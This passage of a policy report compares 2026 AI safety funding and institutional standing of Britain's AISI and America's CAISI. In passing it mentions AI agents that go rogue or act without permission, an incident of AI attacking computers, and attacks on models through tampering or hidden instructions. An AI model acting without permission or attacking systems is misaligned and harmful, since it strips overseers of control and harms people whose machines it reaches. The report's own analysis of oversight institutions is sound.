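| Cyber defence | £154 million | 32% | AI tools to find weaknesses and defend networks |
| AISI | £120 million | 25% | Testing, research and technical standards |
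| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | 8% | Investigating and responding to rogue agents |

Only the last two items, a third of the total, deal mainly with how AI systems behave. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to find dangerous pathogens, and it will be equally useful whether a terrorist made the pathogen with a chatbot's help or it spread from an animal. The cyber money includes a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and probably the £60 million National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks. These programmes may reduce the harm that people can do with AI, but they don't make AI models themselves safer.

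The biosecurity laboratory also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The two companies will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the government is putting into the whole biosecurity initiative. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and they tie the laboratory to commercial systems it doesn't control.

The industrial part of the package includes some money for AI assurance. It gives £60 million to a scheme through which the government buys new technology, to be spent on health and social care and on "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". This makes the government a civilian customer for assurance, though the Treasury did not say how much of the £60 million will go to assurance.

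The Treasury mentions testing new systems and developing standards as uses for AISI's £120 million but does not divide the money between misuse and loss of control, so AISI could spend most of it on cyber tests or use it to replace the outside money that its alignment grants relied on. The agentic security unit is a clearer change, since the government is paying for a team to deal with AI systems that act without permission.

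In the United States, the new money would mainly pay for security tests. NIST's request covers cyber, chemical and biological threats, as well as Chinese models and the state of AI progress. The House bill lists seven kinds of attack on AI systems, including tampering with a model and tricking it with hidden instructions. It also mentions interpretability and reliability and lets the director assess any relevant system, so CAISI could study loss of control. Obernolte's best argument for more money was a case in which AI attacked people's computers, but the bill's list mostly covers attacks by people on AI. Lawmakers drafted the bill before that case and would need to amend it to make the duties match his argument.

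### Comparing the two countries

The two countries differ in several conditions that might affect funding.

| Condition | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to geopolitical shocks | Closer to Russia's war and dependent on an ally for protection | At war with Iran, but less exposed to Russia |
| Exposure to AI incidents | Relies on foreign models and has little control over them | Home of the main developers and some of their victims |
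| Security customer | Close work with defence and crime agencies, but no known customer that funds AISI | Consultation and classified testing, but no known customer that funds CAISI |
| Host department | Science department, whose ministers can move money | NIST, whose budget needs a decision by Congress |
| Political support | Both main parties, with close ties to the prime minister | Both parties in Congress, but an unreliable White House |
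| New money in 2026 | £120 million | None by early December |

Exposure to war does not predict well whether AI safety budgets rise. The United States was fighting Iran, and its defence request grew enormously, but CAISI got nothing from it. Britain was more exposed to the loss of American protection, yet AISI's budget stayed flat for more than a year after doubts about that protection began.

The extra money in 2026 came from the Treasury, not from a military customer buying tests, so military demand does not explain the increase either. AISI does work with the defence laboratory, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office, as ZDNet Korea notes, and these bodies can argue for it in government. Contacts in security agencies may be enough to help an institute, even if those agencies never pay it.

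The budget process accounts for much of the difference. A British chancellor can announce an increase and expect Parliament to approve it. CAISI had support from the US president's science adviser and a unanimous House committee, but neither could appropriate money. Under a stopgap law, even a programme that everybody supports usually has to wait for an increase. Britain acted about three months after the July attack, while Congress was still arguing about the federal budget.

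Two cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most. Britain had the more favourable host department, closer ties to security agencies and firmer support from the head of government, and any one of these could explain its larger increase. Some may also be results of funding rather than causes. AISI might have influential supporters because it could afford to hire good people early. The AI incidents also affected every country, because governments everywhere use or fear the same few models. Comparing Britain with the United States therefore shows how each government responded to the incidents, but not what it would have done without them.

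The American result may also change if Congress adopts the full request in its final budget. CAISI's regular funding would then grow by a larger percentage than AISI's, and the two countries would differ mainly in how quickly they raised funding.

### Why CAISI's expertise counted for little

Money only partly explains CAISI's weak position. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. Yet it played only a small part in the June decision to block Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department formally made that decision, but the real argument was among White House officials, the treasury secretary and business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but the tests seem to have had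 little effect on the outcome.

The White House had already weakened CAISI's leadership. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The publishing ban makes it harder for CAISI to build a reputation outside government, and such quick removal of a director also hurts its ability to build one inside government.

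AISI also lacks the power to regulate, so legal authority can't be the whole explanation. AISI has better access to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities that AISI found in their models but none from CAISI. That may reflect AISI's larger staff, although some of CAISI's findings could be classified.

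The House bill would do more for CAISI's access to policymakers than for its budget. CAISI's director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. A legal mandate would also make CAISI harder to abolish. But officials could still ignore its findings, and companies could still refuse to cooperate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

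Some members of Congress would rather give another body the authority. Lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth can conflict with safety. In November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill under which the National Security Agency (NSA) would review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. The United States could therefore test AI models much more thoroughly without expanding CAISI.
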